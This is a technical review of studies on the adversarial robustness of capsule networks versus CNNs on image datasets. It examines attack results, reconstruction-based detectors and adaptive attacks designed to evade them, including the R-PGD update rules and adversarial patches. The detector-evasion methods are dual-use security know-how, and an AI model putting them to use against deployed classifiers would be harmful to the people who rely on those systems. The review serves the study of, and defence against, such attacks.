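| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner (targeted) | 1.40 / 1.82 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.37 / 0.23 |
| Boundary (untargeted) | 3.07 / 3.26 | 1.24 / 0.93 | 2.42 / 1.88 | 1.38 / 0.72 |
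| DeepFool (untargeted) | 1.07 / 2.02 | 0.31 / 0.55 | 0.41 / 0.80 | 0.23 / 0.16 |
| Universal (untargeted) | 6.71 / 11.45 | 2.61 / 5.31 | 2.46 / 8.59 | 2.45 / 2.70 |

The Carlini-Wagner and boundary attacks both needed smaller changes to fool the CapsNet than to fool the convolutional network on three of the four datasets. The Carlini-Wagner difference is too small to mean anything on Fashion-MNIST but large on CIFAR-10, where the average change of 0.23 amounts to about one brightness level out of 255 in each colour value if spread evenly over the image. On MNIST, all four attacks needed a larger change to fool the CapsNet, by 30% for Carlini-Wagner and 6% for the boundary attack.

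The results were very different under DeepFool and the universal attack. On three datasets, DeepFool had to make nearly twice as large a change to fool the CapsNet as to fool the convolutional network, and the universal pattern for SVHN had to be three and a half times as large. These two attacks alone would suggest that capsules are clearly more robust, except perhaps on CIFAR-10.

However, DeepFool's results on the CapsNets can't be close to the true minimum. DeepFool is an untargeted attack, while Carlini-Wagner was targeted. Every successful targeted image is also a successful untargeted one, so the smallest untargeted change is never larger than the smallest targeted change. The CNN results fit this rule, as DeepFool needed 24% to 39% less distortion than Carlini-Wagner. On the CapsNets, DeepFool needed more distortion than Carlini-Wagner on MNIST (2.02 against 1.82), Fashion-MNIST (0.55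 against 0.50) and SVHN (0.80 against 0.60).

The two smaller gaps could be partly chance, since Michels and colleagues attacked 1,000 random images with DeepFool and 500 with Carlini-Wagner, and reported no measure of spread. But even equal figures would be suspicious, because DeepFool should have needed a much smaller perturbation. The Carlini-Wagner attack also had a harder task, because with κ set to 1 it had to push the target class's score clearly past the others instead of stopping at the boundary.

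This failure can easily distort a comparison of the two networks. If an evaluator takes the smallest figure in the table for each network, which is normally good practice, CapsNets appear to need changes 46% to 70% larger than CNNs do on every dataset except CIFAR-10. But on those three datasets the evaluator would be comparing a targeted attack on the CapsNet with an untargeted attack on the CNN, because the untargeted attack on the CapsNet went wrong.

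The cause may be the curvature of the squashing function. Michels and colleagues describe DeepFool as approximating the network's probabilities, which for a CapsNet are the squashed lengths. Take a capsule whose length is 3 before squashing and 0.9 after. The slope of the squashing function there is 0.06, so a linear estimate of how far the unsquashed length must fall to bring the output down to 0.5 is 6.7, while the actual figure is 2. An attack that relies on the linear estimate will overshoot. This can't be the whole explanation, since a CNN's softmax is also flat when the network is confident. Routing may also contribute, because the coupling coefficients change with the image.

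The boundary attack is untargeted, yet it needed larger changes than the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack in all eight cases, so its random walk had clearly stopped short of the smallest change. It is still useful here because, on each dataset, the same network was easier to fool with both attacks, although they search in completely different ways. This agreement is the study's best evidence that attackers can fool CapsNets as easily as CNNs. On CIFAR-10, the CapsNet was even easier to fool than the CNN.

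### What happened when the images changed hands

Michels and colleagues also tested each network on images made to fool the other. They drew the images at random from the test sets, so some of the errors would have occurred without any attack. The table therefore includes each network's error on clean images:

| Network and images | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet, clean | 0.6% | 7.4% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
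| CapsNet, DeepFool images from the CNN | 0.9% | 10.9% | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| CapsNet, boundary images from the CNN | 14.2% | 14.6% | 12.9% | 26.1% |
| CapsNet, universal patterns from the CNN | 38.2% | 25.7% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| CNN, clean | 0.6% | 7.1% | 7.4% | 11.8% |
| CNN, DeepFool images from the CapsNet | 4.3% | 8.5% | 13.5% | 11.8% |
| CNN, boundary images from the CapsNet | 8.8% | 9.5% | 10.5% | 13.4% |
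| CNN, universal patterns from the CapsNet | 4.9% | 20.4% | 35.0% | 25.9% |

DeepFool images made against one network caused few extra errors on the other, and on CIFAR-10 the CNN made no more mistakes on them than on clean images. Carlini-Wagner images produced the target label on the other network in only 0.8% to 3.8% of cases. These results are weak evidence about either architecture, because both attacks search for the smallest change that works. The altered image is barely across one network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary is seldom in exactly the same place.

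The universal patterns transferred far better, and the results point to a problem with the white-box attack on the capsule models. On SVHN, patterns built on the CNN had an average size of 2.46 and caused the CapsNet to misclassify 53.4% of images. Patterns built on the CapsNet itself, with full access to its gradients, needed an average size of 8.59 to bring accuracy below 50%. The white-box attack therefore missed patterns less than a third as large that did about the same damage.

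Athalye and colleagues listed a black-box attack beating a white-box one as a symptom of gradient masking. The white-box attack here relied on FGSM, a single-step method that had also stalled on the EM-routing network Peer and colleagues attacked. The large universal patterns are therefore better evidence of a poor attack than of a robust network.

*On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* labels the universal figures in these rows as accuracies, but its poster labels them as fooling rates, so their meaning is uncertain. The poster's label fits the text better. For SVHN the difference hardly matters, since an accuracy of 53.4% would still mean that the CNN's patterns made the CapsNet wrong on nearly half the images.

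The two kinds of pattern also look different. When Michels and colleagues plotted them with t-SNE, a method that draws similar high-dimensional points close together on a flat map, the CNN's patterns and the CapsNet's formed separate clusters. Gradients in the two networks evidently lead to different patterns, but the CNN's patterns worked on both networks, so this difference doesn't mean that the networks have different weaknesses.

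### Capsule designs that did better under short attacks

Other studies favour particular capsule designs, such as the self-routing network that Hahn and colleagues found most robust under FGSM. Each of its capsules chooses where to send its vote with a small learned layer of its own:

cᵢⱼ = softmax(Wᵢʳᵒᵘᵗᵉ uᵢ)ⱼ

The self-routing network computes its routing weights once, without a loop. Hahn and colleagues compared it with a mixture of experts, a model in which several small networks each specialise in certain inputs. A small change in the input should affect the average of many separately trained experts less than it affects any one expert. Consistent with this, adding capsules to each layer made the self-routing network harder to fool, while the networks that relied on agreement often became easier to fool.

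All the models shared convolutional layers from ResNet-20, a 20-layer CNN whose shortcut connections let signals skip layers. One of the two CNN baselines had an extra convolutional layer, to check whether capsules did better merely because they had more parameters. Error rates on unaltered CIFAR-10 images were 7.9% and 10.0% for the two CNNs and 8.2% for the self-routing network with one routing step. Hahn and colleagues averaged the attack results over five training runs.

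The comparison is weak because it includes only two attacks, FGSM and, in an appendix, BIM, and neither was adaptive. The self-routing network's lead can't come from gradients lost in repeated rounds of routing, because it has no routing loop. But FGSM's single step may still have been too crude, for reasons unrelated to routing.

In *MSPCaps*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2025) built a capsule network that extracts features at three scales and routes them, again without a loop, by looking for the best match between fine and coarse votes. On CIFAR-10, the large version is 92.9% accurate with 10.9 million parameters, and the small version is 88.7% accurate with 344,000. Under the same two attacks, FGSM and 10-step BIM, the large version stayed accurate as the bound grew. The small version was less accurate than the original CapsNet at bounds above 0.01, even though its clean accuracy was about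 14 points higher.

Hu and colleagues compared their models only with the original CapsNet, so the experiment doesn't show whether capsules resist attack better than CNNs. The large model's stability is also odd, because they did not use adversarial training and ordinary networks lose accuracy quickly under iterative attacks.

One possible explanation is that Hu and colleagues trained with the margin loss, which gives an attacker no gradient on confidently classified images. If the attack used the same loss, neither BIM nor FGSM would have changed those images at all. A larger and more accurate network would classify more images confidently and would look more robust for that reason alone. This remains a guess, because they do not specify the attack's loss and tested no adaptive attack. PGD with a random start or an attack on the unsquashed lengths would have settled the question.

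### A black-box attack on four images

Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2019), in *CapsAttacks*, avoided the gradient problem with a greedy black-box attack that needs only the network's output probabilities. They used a German dataset of traffic signs in 43 classes, usually called GTSRB. The attack repeats the following steps:

1. Find the 100 pixels in each colour channel where brightness varies most, because people are least likely to notice changes there.
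2. Estimate for each of these pixels whether adding or subtracting a fixed amount does more to raise the target class's probability relative to the others.
3. Multiply the estimated gain by the local variation and change the 20 values with the highest products.
4. Stop once the total change, with changes in smooth areas counting for more, passes a limit on what people would overlook.

The CapsNet misclassified a 120 km/h sign as "double curve" after 13 rounds of the attack, within the visibility limit. When the target was a less likely class, the attack exceeded the visibility limit without succeeding. On the same sign, the attack fooled a five-layer CNN after six rounds, but fooled a nine-layer CNN only after exceeding the visibility limit. On a second sign, it fooled the CapsNet and the nine-layer CNN only after the changes had become visible. Marchisio and colleagues concluded that the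 CapsNet was more robust than the shallow CNN and slightly less robust than the deep one.

Two images are too few to support a ranking, and the target class also differed between networks. The shallow CNN's clean accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 97.7% for the deep CNN.

The CapsNet's probabilities were also strangely low, with only 3.7% for the correct class on the first sign. Marchisio and colleagues suggested in the later journal version that capsule networks might be calibrated differently. A simpler explanation is that they applied a softmax to the capsule lengths. With 43 lengths between 0 and 1, the highest probability a softmax can give is e / (e + 42), or about 6.1%, which requires one capsule to have length 1 and all the others length 0. If so, the narrow gaps between classes come more from the softmax than from any uncertainty in the network, and comparing them with a CNN's gaps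 is not informative.

That journal version, Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2023), in *SeVuc*, added two CIFAR-10 images and two deeper networks. The networks were ResNet-20 and DeepCaps, an 18-layer capsule network with nearly the same accuracy. DeepCaps misclassified a picture of a truck after six rounds of the attack, and ResNet-20 after five. ResNet-20 misclassified a picture of a bird after nine rounds, when the change had just reached the visibility limit, while DeepCaps did so only once the change was clearly visible. Both results favour the capsule network, but the evidence from the two papers covers only four images.

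### DeepCaps against ResNet-20

The most substantial evidence for a capsule advantage comes from Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023), in *RobCaps*. They attacked DeepCaps, ResNet-20, the original CapsNet and a plain CNN of the same depth as DeepCaps. DeepCaps and ResNet-20 had clean accuracies of 91.52% and 91.48% on CIFAR-10, so the main comparison was again a fair one at the start. Under PGD, they kept the following accuracies:

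| Dataset | ε | DeepCaps | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 1.20% | 86.78% |
| GTSRB | 0.02 | 50.35% | 18.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 37.49% | 1.41% |

The capsule network did much worse on MNIST but clearly better on the two harder datasets, GTSRB and CIFAR-10. Marchisio and colleagues concluded that capsules help when images are complex. The plain CNN's results partly support this conclusion, because it was less accurate than DeepCaps at every bound on both harder datasets.

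However, the bounds were very small. Those for MNIST and CIFAR-10 were about a sixth of the usual values, and DeepCaps had already lost more than half its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to changes of little more than one brightness level per pixel. Marchisio and colleagues found a difference in how quickly two undefended networks fail.

They also didn't report the number of PGD steps, and they trained the capsule networks with margin loss and the CNNs with cross-entropy. If they used the same losses in the attacks, the capsule networks were harder to attack with PGD for reasons unrelated to robustness.

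A more obvious problem is that they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for only 10 steps on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10, when it normally runs for hundreds or thousands. It fooled both CNNs on every image and DeepCaps on only 86.8% of MNIST images, which they counted as a sign of robustness. But a thorough search with no limit on distortion must always succeed, so the failures show that the attack stopped too early.

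Researchers may choose such short attacks because of the computation routing requires. Gu and colleagues found that multi-step attacks on capsule networks take a lot of computation, since each step must repeat the routing.

When Marchisio and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, it fooled every network, with an average change of 0.34 for DeepCaps, 0.23 for the plain CNN and 0.12 for ResNet-20. Michels and colleagues found the reverse on the same dataset, where fooling the CapsNet took a change of 0.23 and fooling the CNN took 0.37. The sizes aren't directly comparable between the studies, because Marchisio and colleagues enlarged the images to 64×64 pixels, which roughly doubles the L2 distance for the same visible change. The order of the networks can still be compared, and it depends on which capsule network is tested against which CNN. The two studies also disagree about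 MNIST, where the capsule model of Michels and colleagues did relatively well and DeepCaps collapsed under PGD.

The best evidence for DeepCaps comes from transferred PGD images. On GTSRB and CIFAR-10, DeepCaps kept more accuracy on images made with ResNet-20 than ResNet-20 kept on images made with DeepCaps, though the reverse was true on MNIST. The GTSRB and CIFAR-10 results are harder to attribute to gradient masking, because the images DeepCaps faced were made with a CNN's gradients. If DeepCaps's own gradients were misleading, the images made with it should have been weak, and ResNet-20 should have kept more accuracy on them. The experiment didn't test a second CNN on the ResNet-20 images, so the advantage could come from DeepCaps's capsule design or could be shared by almost any network other than ResNet-20.

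Marchisio and colleagues also trained DeepCaps on PGD images. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average change made by the Carlini-Wagner attack from 0.34 to 0.84 and reduced its success rate from 100% to 96.6%, though the attack again ran for only a few steps. This standard defence therefore helped the capsule network. They gave no matching figures for an adversarially trained CNN, so it is unclear whether capsules add anything to the defence.

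None of the studies in this comparison used an attack designed around how capsules work. Michels and colleagues came closest by converting capsule lengths, and the capsule model's advantage then disappeared on three of the four datasets.

### The claim in 2025

The older view still appears in *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025), the doctoral thesis of Sabour, who was first author on the 2017 CapsNet paper. Sabour describes capsule networks as "robust to various challenges, including viewpoint changes and adversarial attacks" and credits their architecture for this. This description is in a chapter first published in 2021, and Sabour explains that the thesis chapters have not been significantly rewritten. The chapter's experiments concern a network that learns to find the parts of moving objects, and none involves an adversarial attack.

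## Flagging attacks by reconstruction error

Hinton's group soon turned to a different defence, which aims to flag adversarial images as suspect rather than classify them correctly. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton proposed it in *DARCCC* (2018) to address a weakness in their matrix capsules, which had done no better than a CNN on adversarial images transferred from another model. All three then worked with Qin and others to develop the detector further and design an attack against it.

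### How the detector works

The detector uses CapsNet's decoder to redraw an image x from the winning capsule alone. It then measures the Euclidean distance between the drawing and the input:

d(x) = ‖r(v) − x‖₂

Here v is the output of the winning capsule and r(v) is the decoder's reconstruction. The detector flags the image if d(x) is above a threshold θ.

Suppose an attacker alters a 6 so that the network labels it a 1. The decoder learned to reconstruct 1s from the capsule for 1, so it produces something like a 1, which is far from the 6 in the input. On clean MNIST digits, Qin and colleagues found that reconstructions from the correct capsule were much closer to the input than those from the other nine capsules. Flagging inputs with a large reconstruction error requires no examples of attacks, and the decoder adds little computation.

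Both teams set θ at the 95th percentile of the distances for clean validation images, so the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean images. They didn't tune it further, and noted that the best threshold depends on how often attacks occur. This rate is convenient for comparing models but would be a problem where attacks are rare. If 10 images in 10,000 are attacks and the detector catches all 10, it also flags about 500 clean images, so only about one flag in 50 is correct.

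### Two convolutional networks with decoders

For comparison, the researchers also built two CNNs with decoders. In CNN+CR, they divided the last hidden layer into one group of neurons per class. The sum of each group is the score for its class, and the decoder receives only the group of the predicted class. Frosst and colleagues called this model "Masked CNN+R". In CNN+R, the decoder receives the whole layer.

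The two CNNs differ only in this masking, so comparing them isolates the effect of conditioning the reconstruction on the predicted class. Comparing CapsNet with CNN+CR shows what capsules add when both models have class-conditional reconstructions, although it can't separate the effect of routing from that of the other parts of the capsule design.

Qin and colleagues gave all three models the same number of parameters and the same kind of decoder, with hidden layers of 512 and 1,024 neurons. On clean images, the models misclassified 0.6% to 0.7% of MNIST digits, 9.3% to 9.6% of Fashion-MNIST images and 9.3% to 10.7% of SVHN images. CapsNet had the highest error rate on SVHN.

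### Results against standard attacks

Qin and colleagues measured the success rate, which is the share of all attacked images that were given the wrong label the attacker wanted. They also measured the undetected rate, which is the share of all attacked images that were given that label and escaped the detector. Failed attacks count towards neither rate, because a detector doesn't need to catch an image that the network still labels correctly.

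They used a perturbation bound of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for the other two datasets. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps on MNIST, 500 on Fashion-MNIST and 200 on SVHN, so these attacks were far longer than many of those used to compare capsules with CNNs. The white-box results for targeted attacks were as follows, with the success rate first and the undetected rate second:

| Attack and dataset | CapsNet | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
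|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, MNIST | 86% / 0% | 95% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| PGD, Fashion-MNIST | 55% / 10% | 89% / 28% | 98% / 19% |
| PGD, SVHN | 84% / 46% | 99% / 90% | 100% / 86% |
| Carlini-Wagner, MNIST | 99% / 2% | 89% / 8% | 100% / 47% |
| Carlini-Wagner, Fashion-MNIST | 100% / 26% | 87% / 37% | 99% / 81% |
| Carlini-Wagner, SVHN | 100% / 90% | 99% / 93% | 100% / 94% |

On MNIST, PGD changed CapsNet's label for most images, and the detector caught all of these attacks. It also caught every successful PGD attack on both CNNs, so this result is not evidence that capsules make attacks easier to detect.

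Detecting an attack may not show that the detector responded to a mismatch between the drawing and the class. An attack that changes all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 8.4. A decoder trained to draw clean digits can't reproduce this noise, so the distance d(x) rises whichever class it draws. Two results fit this explanation. Frosst and colleagues found that the detector flagged altered images whether or not the label had changed. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises the change to the image, escaped detection more often than PGD. In its untargeted form on MNIST, it went undetected on 19% of images for CapsNet, 28% for CNN+CR and 63% for CNN+R, while PGD was always detected on all three.

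CapsNet had the lowest undetected rate in every row of the table, but not for untargeted PGD attacks on Fashion-MNIST, which went undetected on 51% of images for CapsNet, 24% for CNN+CR and 34% for CNN+R. When Gu and colleagues later repeated this experiment, they got almost the same figure for CapsNet, 51.4%, but 67.9% and 75.7% for the CNNs, so CapsNet had the lowest rate. The detector's performance on a CNN evidently depends on details of training or attack that differed between the two papers.

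Conditioning the reconstruction on the class made a clear difference only against the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Under targeted PGD, CNN+R had a lower undetected rate than CNN+CR on both Fashion-MNIST and SVHN.

Qin and colleagues also ran black-box attacks on MNIST, using a substitute with the same architecture as the target. Targeted PGD succeeded on 1.5% of images for CapsNet, 7.8% for CNN+CR and 7.4% for CNN+R, and the detector caught all the successful attacks. But an attacker can choose any substitute. Michels and colleagues found that universal patterns transferred better from a CNN to a CapsNet than the other way round, so using a substitute with the target's architecture may have made the capsule network look more robust than it is. Frosst and colleagues used an ordinary CNN as the substitute for all three models, though only with the one-step FGSM, and reported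 that the detector caught the successful attacks accurately on all three.

### Corrupted digits

An image can be unusual without an attacker. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, applied corruptions such as fog, blur, rotation and stray lines to the MNIST test digits, choosing changes that leave the digit readable to people. Their final benchmark has 15 corruptions from a larger pool of 31. Qin and colleagues tested their detector on 17 corruptions, some of them from outside the final 15. The table gives the five most informative, with the error rate first and the share of images both misclassified and undetected second:

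| Corruption | CapsNet | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 92.0% / 0.0% | 72.0% / 32.6% | 73.4% / 49.4% |
| Fog | 83.7% / 0.0% | 66.0% / 0.5% | 65.6% / 0.1% |
| Frost | 70.6% / 0.0% | 37.6% / 0.0% | 36.2% / 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 10.3% / 4.1% | 6.7% / 4.2% | 8.9% / 6.4% |
| Rotation | 6.5% / 2.2% | 6.1% / 1.6% | 6.5% / 3.4% |

The capsule network's undetected rate did not exceed 4.1% on any corruption. Its advantage over the CNNs was clearest on changed contrast, where the CNNs made many undetected errors. On most other corruptions, all three models had undetected rates close to zero.

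The detector did well here partly because the capsule network misclassified so many images and the images were so unlike anything the decoder could produce. With frost added, CapsNet misclassified nearly twice as many digits as the CNNs. Mu and Gilmer found that the capsule network from DARCCC had a mean accuracy of 77.6% over their 15 corruptions, compared with 91.2% for a simple CNN. With fog added, its accuracy was 16.3%, compared with 91.7% for the CNN. The capsule network was slightly better on shifted and sheared digits.

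The undetected rate also ignores false alarms on corrupted images. With Gaussian noise, for example, CapsNet labelled 88% of digits correctly and the detector caught all its errors, but a detector that flagged every noisy image would have the same undetected rate. Qin and colleagues' test shows that the detector can warn of unfamiliar images, but they didn't report how many correctly labelled corrupted digits it also flagged.

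### An attack on the classifier and the detector

None of these attacks took the detector into account. Frosst and colleagues therefore added the reconstruction distance to BIM, which is possible because the decoder is also differentiable, and called the result R-BIM. They found that R-BIM could get past the detector but changed the label less often than plain BIM, especially on the capsule model. They let the perturbation bound grow by 0.01 per step, so after 100 steps the attack could change any pixel from black to white.

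Qin and colleagues built a stricter version on PGD with a fixed bound, which they called R-PGD. It alternates between two steps. The first changes the perturbation δ to raise the classification loss for the correct label y:

δ ← clip(δ + c · β · sign(∇L(x + δ, y)))

The second changes δ to reduce the distance between the altered image and its drawing:

δ ← clip(δ − c · (1 − β) · sign(∇‖r(v) − (x + δ)‖₂))

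Both gradients are with respect to δ, and v is now the winning capsule's output for the altered image. The step size is c, and β, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of c used in the first step. The second step uses the rest. With c = 0.01 and β = 0.7, the first step moves each pixel by 0.007 and the second by 0.003. In a targeted attack, the first step lowers the loss for the target label instead, and the second uses the reconstruction from the target's capsule.

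The second step can succeed by changing the capsule's output so that the reconstruction comes closer to the image, or by changing the image so that it comes closer to the reconstruction. Changing the image pulls its pixels towards what the decoder produces for the target class, which may help explain why both teams reported that many successful attacks on capsule networks looked like that class.

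In an untargeted attack, the second step may also undo some of the first step's progress towards a wrong label. This can happen when the network still labels the image correctly after the first step, because the second step then improves the reconstruction from the correct capsule.

For targeted attacks, Qin and colleagues also tried adding the two losses together and following a single gradient. The two-step version was stronger, so they used it throughout. It was probably stronger because the sign operation discards the size of each gradient, so β alone sets how far the pixels move for each loss. When the losses are summed, one with much larger gradients can outweigh the other.

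### Fewer successes or better flagging

R-PGD gave the following white-box results, again with the success rate first and the undetected rate second:

| Attack and dataset | CapsNet | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, MNIST | 50.7% / 33.7% | 98.6% / 68.1% | 95.5% / 71.2% |
| Targeted, Fashion-MNIST | 53.7% / 29.8% | 89.8% / 84.4% | 94.6% / 88.4% |
| Targeted, SVHN | 82.0% / 79.2% | 99.0% / 97.9% | 99.5% / 99.3% |
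| Untargeted, MNIST | 88.1% / 37.9% | 99.4% / 87.7% | 95.1% / 70.5% |
| Untargeted, Fashion-MNIST | 84.9% / 75.5% | 91.5% / 86.0% | 98.9% / 90.0% |
| Untargeted, SVHN | 98.9% / 97.5% | 99.9% / 99.5% | 100.0% / 99.9% |

CapsNet had the lowest attack success rate and the lowest undetected rate in every row. Its low undetected rate could mean that the attack rarely changed its label, or that the detector caught more of the attacks that did. Dividing the undetected rate by the success rate gives the share of successful attacks that the detector missed, which helps distinguish the two explanations.

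That division makes sense only if both figures come from the same attack setting. Qin and colleagues tuned β for each model and dataset to get the highest undetected rate, and the success rates appear to have been measured at that same β. At β = 1 the attack has no second step and becomes plain PGD, which succeeded on 86% of MNIST images against CapsNet. If they had chosen β separately for the highest success rate, that rate would be about 86% or more, not 50.7%.

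One pair is doubtful for another reason. For the targeted attack on Fashion-MNIST, the main results give CNN+CR as 89.8% and 84.4%, but the appendix gives 78.1% and 72.0%. In the appendix, 89.8% and 84.4% belong to an untargeted attack based on BIM, so someone probably copied the wrong entry into the main table. The mistake is in both the 2019 and the published versions. It makes little difference to the shares that escaped:

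| Successful attacks that escaped | CapsNet | CNN+CR |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, MNIST | 66% | 69% |
| Targeted, Fashion-MNIST | 55% | 94% (92% with the appendix figures) |
| Targeted, SVHN | 97% | 99% |
| Untargeted, MNIST | 43% | 88% |
| Untargeted, Fashion-MNIST | 89% | 94% |
| Untargeted, SVHN | 99% | over 99% |

About two thirds of the successful targeted attacks on MNIST escaped detection on each model. If the detector had caught successful attacks on CapsNet only as often as on CNN+CR, CapsNet's undetected rate would have been 35.0% instead of 33.7%. Better detection therefore explains about one point of the 34-point gap in undetected rates between the models. The rest of the gap arises because fewer attacks succeeded on CapsNet.

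The detector may still have caused many of the failures. Plain PGD changed 86% of labels on CapsNet but never escaped detection. R-PGD got a third of the images past the detector, but its success rate was only 50.7%. On CNN+CR, trying to evade the detector did not lower the success rate, which was 95% under plain PGD and 98.6% under R-PGD. On MNIST, then, fooling a capsule network and its decoder together was harder than fooling either alone.

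The reconstruction step helped little on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. Without it, targeted PGD succeeded against CapsNet on 55% of Fashion-MNIST images and 84% of SVHN images, and adding it reduced these figures by no more than two points. The lower attack success rates against CapsNet on these datasets come from its resistance to plain PGD, which may be due to gradients that mislead the attacker. Gu and colleagues later got more images past the detector by attacking the capsules' votes directly.

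Better flagging mattered in two rows, targeted Fashion-MNIST and untargeted MNIST, where far fewer of the successful attacks on CapsNet went undetected. It hardly mattered on SVHN, a dataset of colour photographs of digits. The untargeted attack on CapsNet went undetected on 97.5% of images there, so the detector offered almost no protection.

Gu and colleagues also independently checked the untargeted attack on Fashion-MNIST, using R-PGD on the output capsules. The attack's success rate was 89.7% on CapsNet and 96.2% on CNN+CR, and its undetected rate was 78.2% and 81.2% respectively. CapsNet's lead in undetected rate shrank from about ten points to three. Of the successful attacks, 87% escaped detection on CapsNet and 84% on CNN+CR, so the detector did slightly better on the CNN in their experiment.

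Conditioning on the class also did not help consistently. For targeted attacks, CNN+CR had a lower undetected rate than CNN+R at the same false positive rate, so Qin and colleagues concluded that conditioning improves robustness. But the untargeted attack on MNIST went undetected on 87.7% of images for CNN+CR and 70.5% for CNN+R.

These undetected rates are lower limits on what an attacker could achieve. Qin and colleagues used one β for a whole dataset, whereas an attacker can try several values on each image and keep whichever works. R-PGD also keeps reducing the reconstruction distance after it has fallen below θ, when an attacker would do better to concentrate on changing the predicted label.

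### CIFAR-10 and the limits of pixel distance

The detector measures visual similarity by Euclidean distance, which is a poor approximation for many photographs. A picture of striped fabric shifted by the width of one stripe looks the same to a person, but nearly every pixel near an edge may change. Frosst and colleagues wrote that the measure would fail on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Qin and colleagues repeated this claim in the first version of their paper.

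In the published version, they tested CIFAR-10 after all, with a deeper decoder and a capsule network that classified 92.2% of clean images correctly. They attacked it with R-PGD at a bound of 8/255 and compared three ways of passing information to the decoder:

- Their CapsNet kept the winning capsule in its place and set the others to zero.
- "CapsNet All" gave the decoder every class capsule.
- DeepCaps gave it the winning capsule as a single vector, without the zeros for the other classes.

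At equal false positive rates, the masked CapsNet had the lowest undetected rate, DeepCaps was slightly worse and CapsNet All was the worst. Qin and colleagues took this as evidence that class information helps the detector. The gap between the masked CapsNet and CapsNet All supports this, since the two differ only in masking. The DeepCaps result is harder to interpret because Qin and colleagues describe the model inconsistently. In the text they say it gives the decoder more explicit class information, but in a caption they call that information "class-independent". The caption seems more accurate, because DeepCaps gives the decoder a single vector, without the position that shows which class won in the masked CapsNet.

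They presented the CIFAR-10 experiment as proof that the method scales to more complex images, but they published only curves and did not include a CNN for comparison. The experiment therefore can't show that capsules help on CIFAR-10. They also found that black-box R-PGD escaped detection much less often than the white-box version, and concluded that capsule networks greatly reduce the transfer of attacks. Without results for a CNN, we can't tell whether that drop was unusual.

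Even after this test, they expected pixel distance to fail on ImageNet and on SUN, a dataset of scenes. They also saw a problem with backgrounds, because the decoder must draw the whole image from the capsule of one class, but a photograph of a dog also contains grass, furniture or people. If the capsule doesn't encode these, even clean images will differ greatly from their reconstructions, and the threshold must rise to keep false alarms at 5%. An attack can then stay below the higher threshold. Training the capsule to encode the background would avoid this, but the capsule would then no longer represent a single object, which is its purpose.

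*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020) kept the distance threshold and added two more detectors. One compares the reconstructions from different capsules, and the other runs the reconstruction back through the classifier. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) instead measures reconstruction error inside an ordinary network. Small auxiliary networks learn to reconstruct the activity of earlier layers from that of the last layer, and a large error suggests an attack. This method doesn't need to reconstruct every pixel of a background.

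### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that an attacker could print and place in a scene. It covers a connected area, and the attacker designs it to work on many images. Deng, Rahman and Wright (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks*, reasoned that a detector that fails against nearly invisible noise might still catch a conspicuous patch. They simulated the patches digitally rather than printing them.

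They tested three networks with class-conditional decoders. The first was a CNN based on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and the second was the 2018 capsule network with EM routing. For the third, they improved that capsule network by randomly switching off capsules during training and adding a learned constant matrix to each vote. These changes raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 68.0% to 76.2%, still below the CNN's 80.8%.

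To make a patch, Deng and colleagues optimised its pixels over many images, positions and rotations until the network favoured a chosen target class. For the adaptive version, they added the reconstruction distance to the loss:

J = J_class + λ · d

J_class falls as the target class pulls ahead of the others, d is a scaled form of the reconstruction distance, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about detection. They tried 14 positive values of λ up to 10,000. In the evaluation each patch covered 40% of the image, because smaller ones seldom fooled the networks. The table gives the results at the λ that produced the most undetected successes, with the share of images that fooled the classifier first and the share that also escaped the detector second:

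| Dataset | CNN | EM-routing capsules | Improved capsules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3% / 0.2% | 2.5% / 0.6% | 1.7% / 0.6% |
| SVHN | 3.5% / 2.6% | 12.2% / 10.6% | 14.2% / 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 44.9% / 35.6% | 56.8% / 47.2% | 36.5% / 29.4% |

On MNIST, the detector flagged 87% of patched images on the original capsule network and 81% on the improved one, but only 8% on the CNN, barely above the 5% false positive rate on clean images. The CNN was still the safest of the three because the patches almost never fooled it. It was also the safest on SVHN, by a wider margin.

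The improved capsule network did best on CIFAR-10, with 29.4% of patched images both fooling it and escaping detection, compared with 35.6% for the CNN. On all three networks, about four fifths of the successful patches escaped detection, so better flagging doesn't explain the difference. The lead may also be partly luck. When Deng and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 2 and then to 2.5 on the CNN, the undetected success rate went from 34% to 26% and then to 35%, so the optimisation alone can change the results by more than the gap between the two networks.

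Deng and colleagues concluded that the detector remains partly effective against adaptive patches, unlike against small perturbations. It did catch some successful patches in every test, but on CIFAR-10 it missed most of them, even though each patch covered two fifths of the image.

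## The 2020 deflecting defence and how hard it was tested

The 2019 reconstruction detector offered almost no protection on SVHN against attackers who took it into account. In 2020, Yao Qin, Nicholas Frosst, Colin Raffel, Garrison Cottrell and Geoffrey Hinton proposed a stronger system in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*. It combines three detectors, and they reported that only 28.9% of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 both succeeded and escaped detection. They also asked people to label attacked images, and argued that the system had deflected many of the attacks, meaning that the altered images had come to look like the target class. A stronger attack might weaken both claims by getting more images past the detectors and changing them less visibly.

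### Class capsules and background capsules

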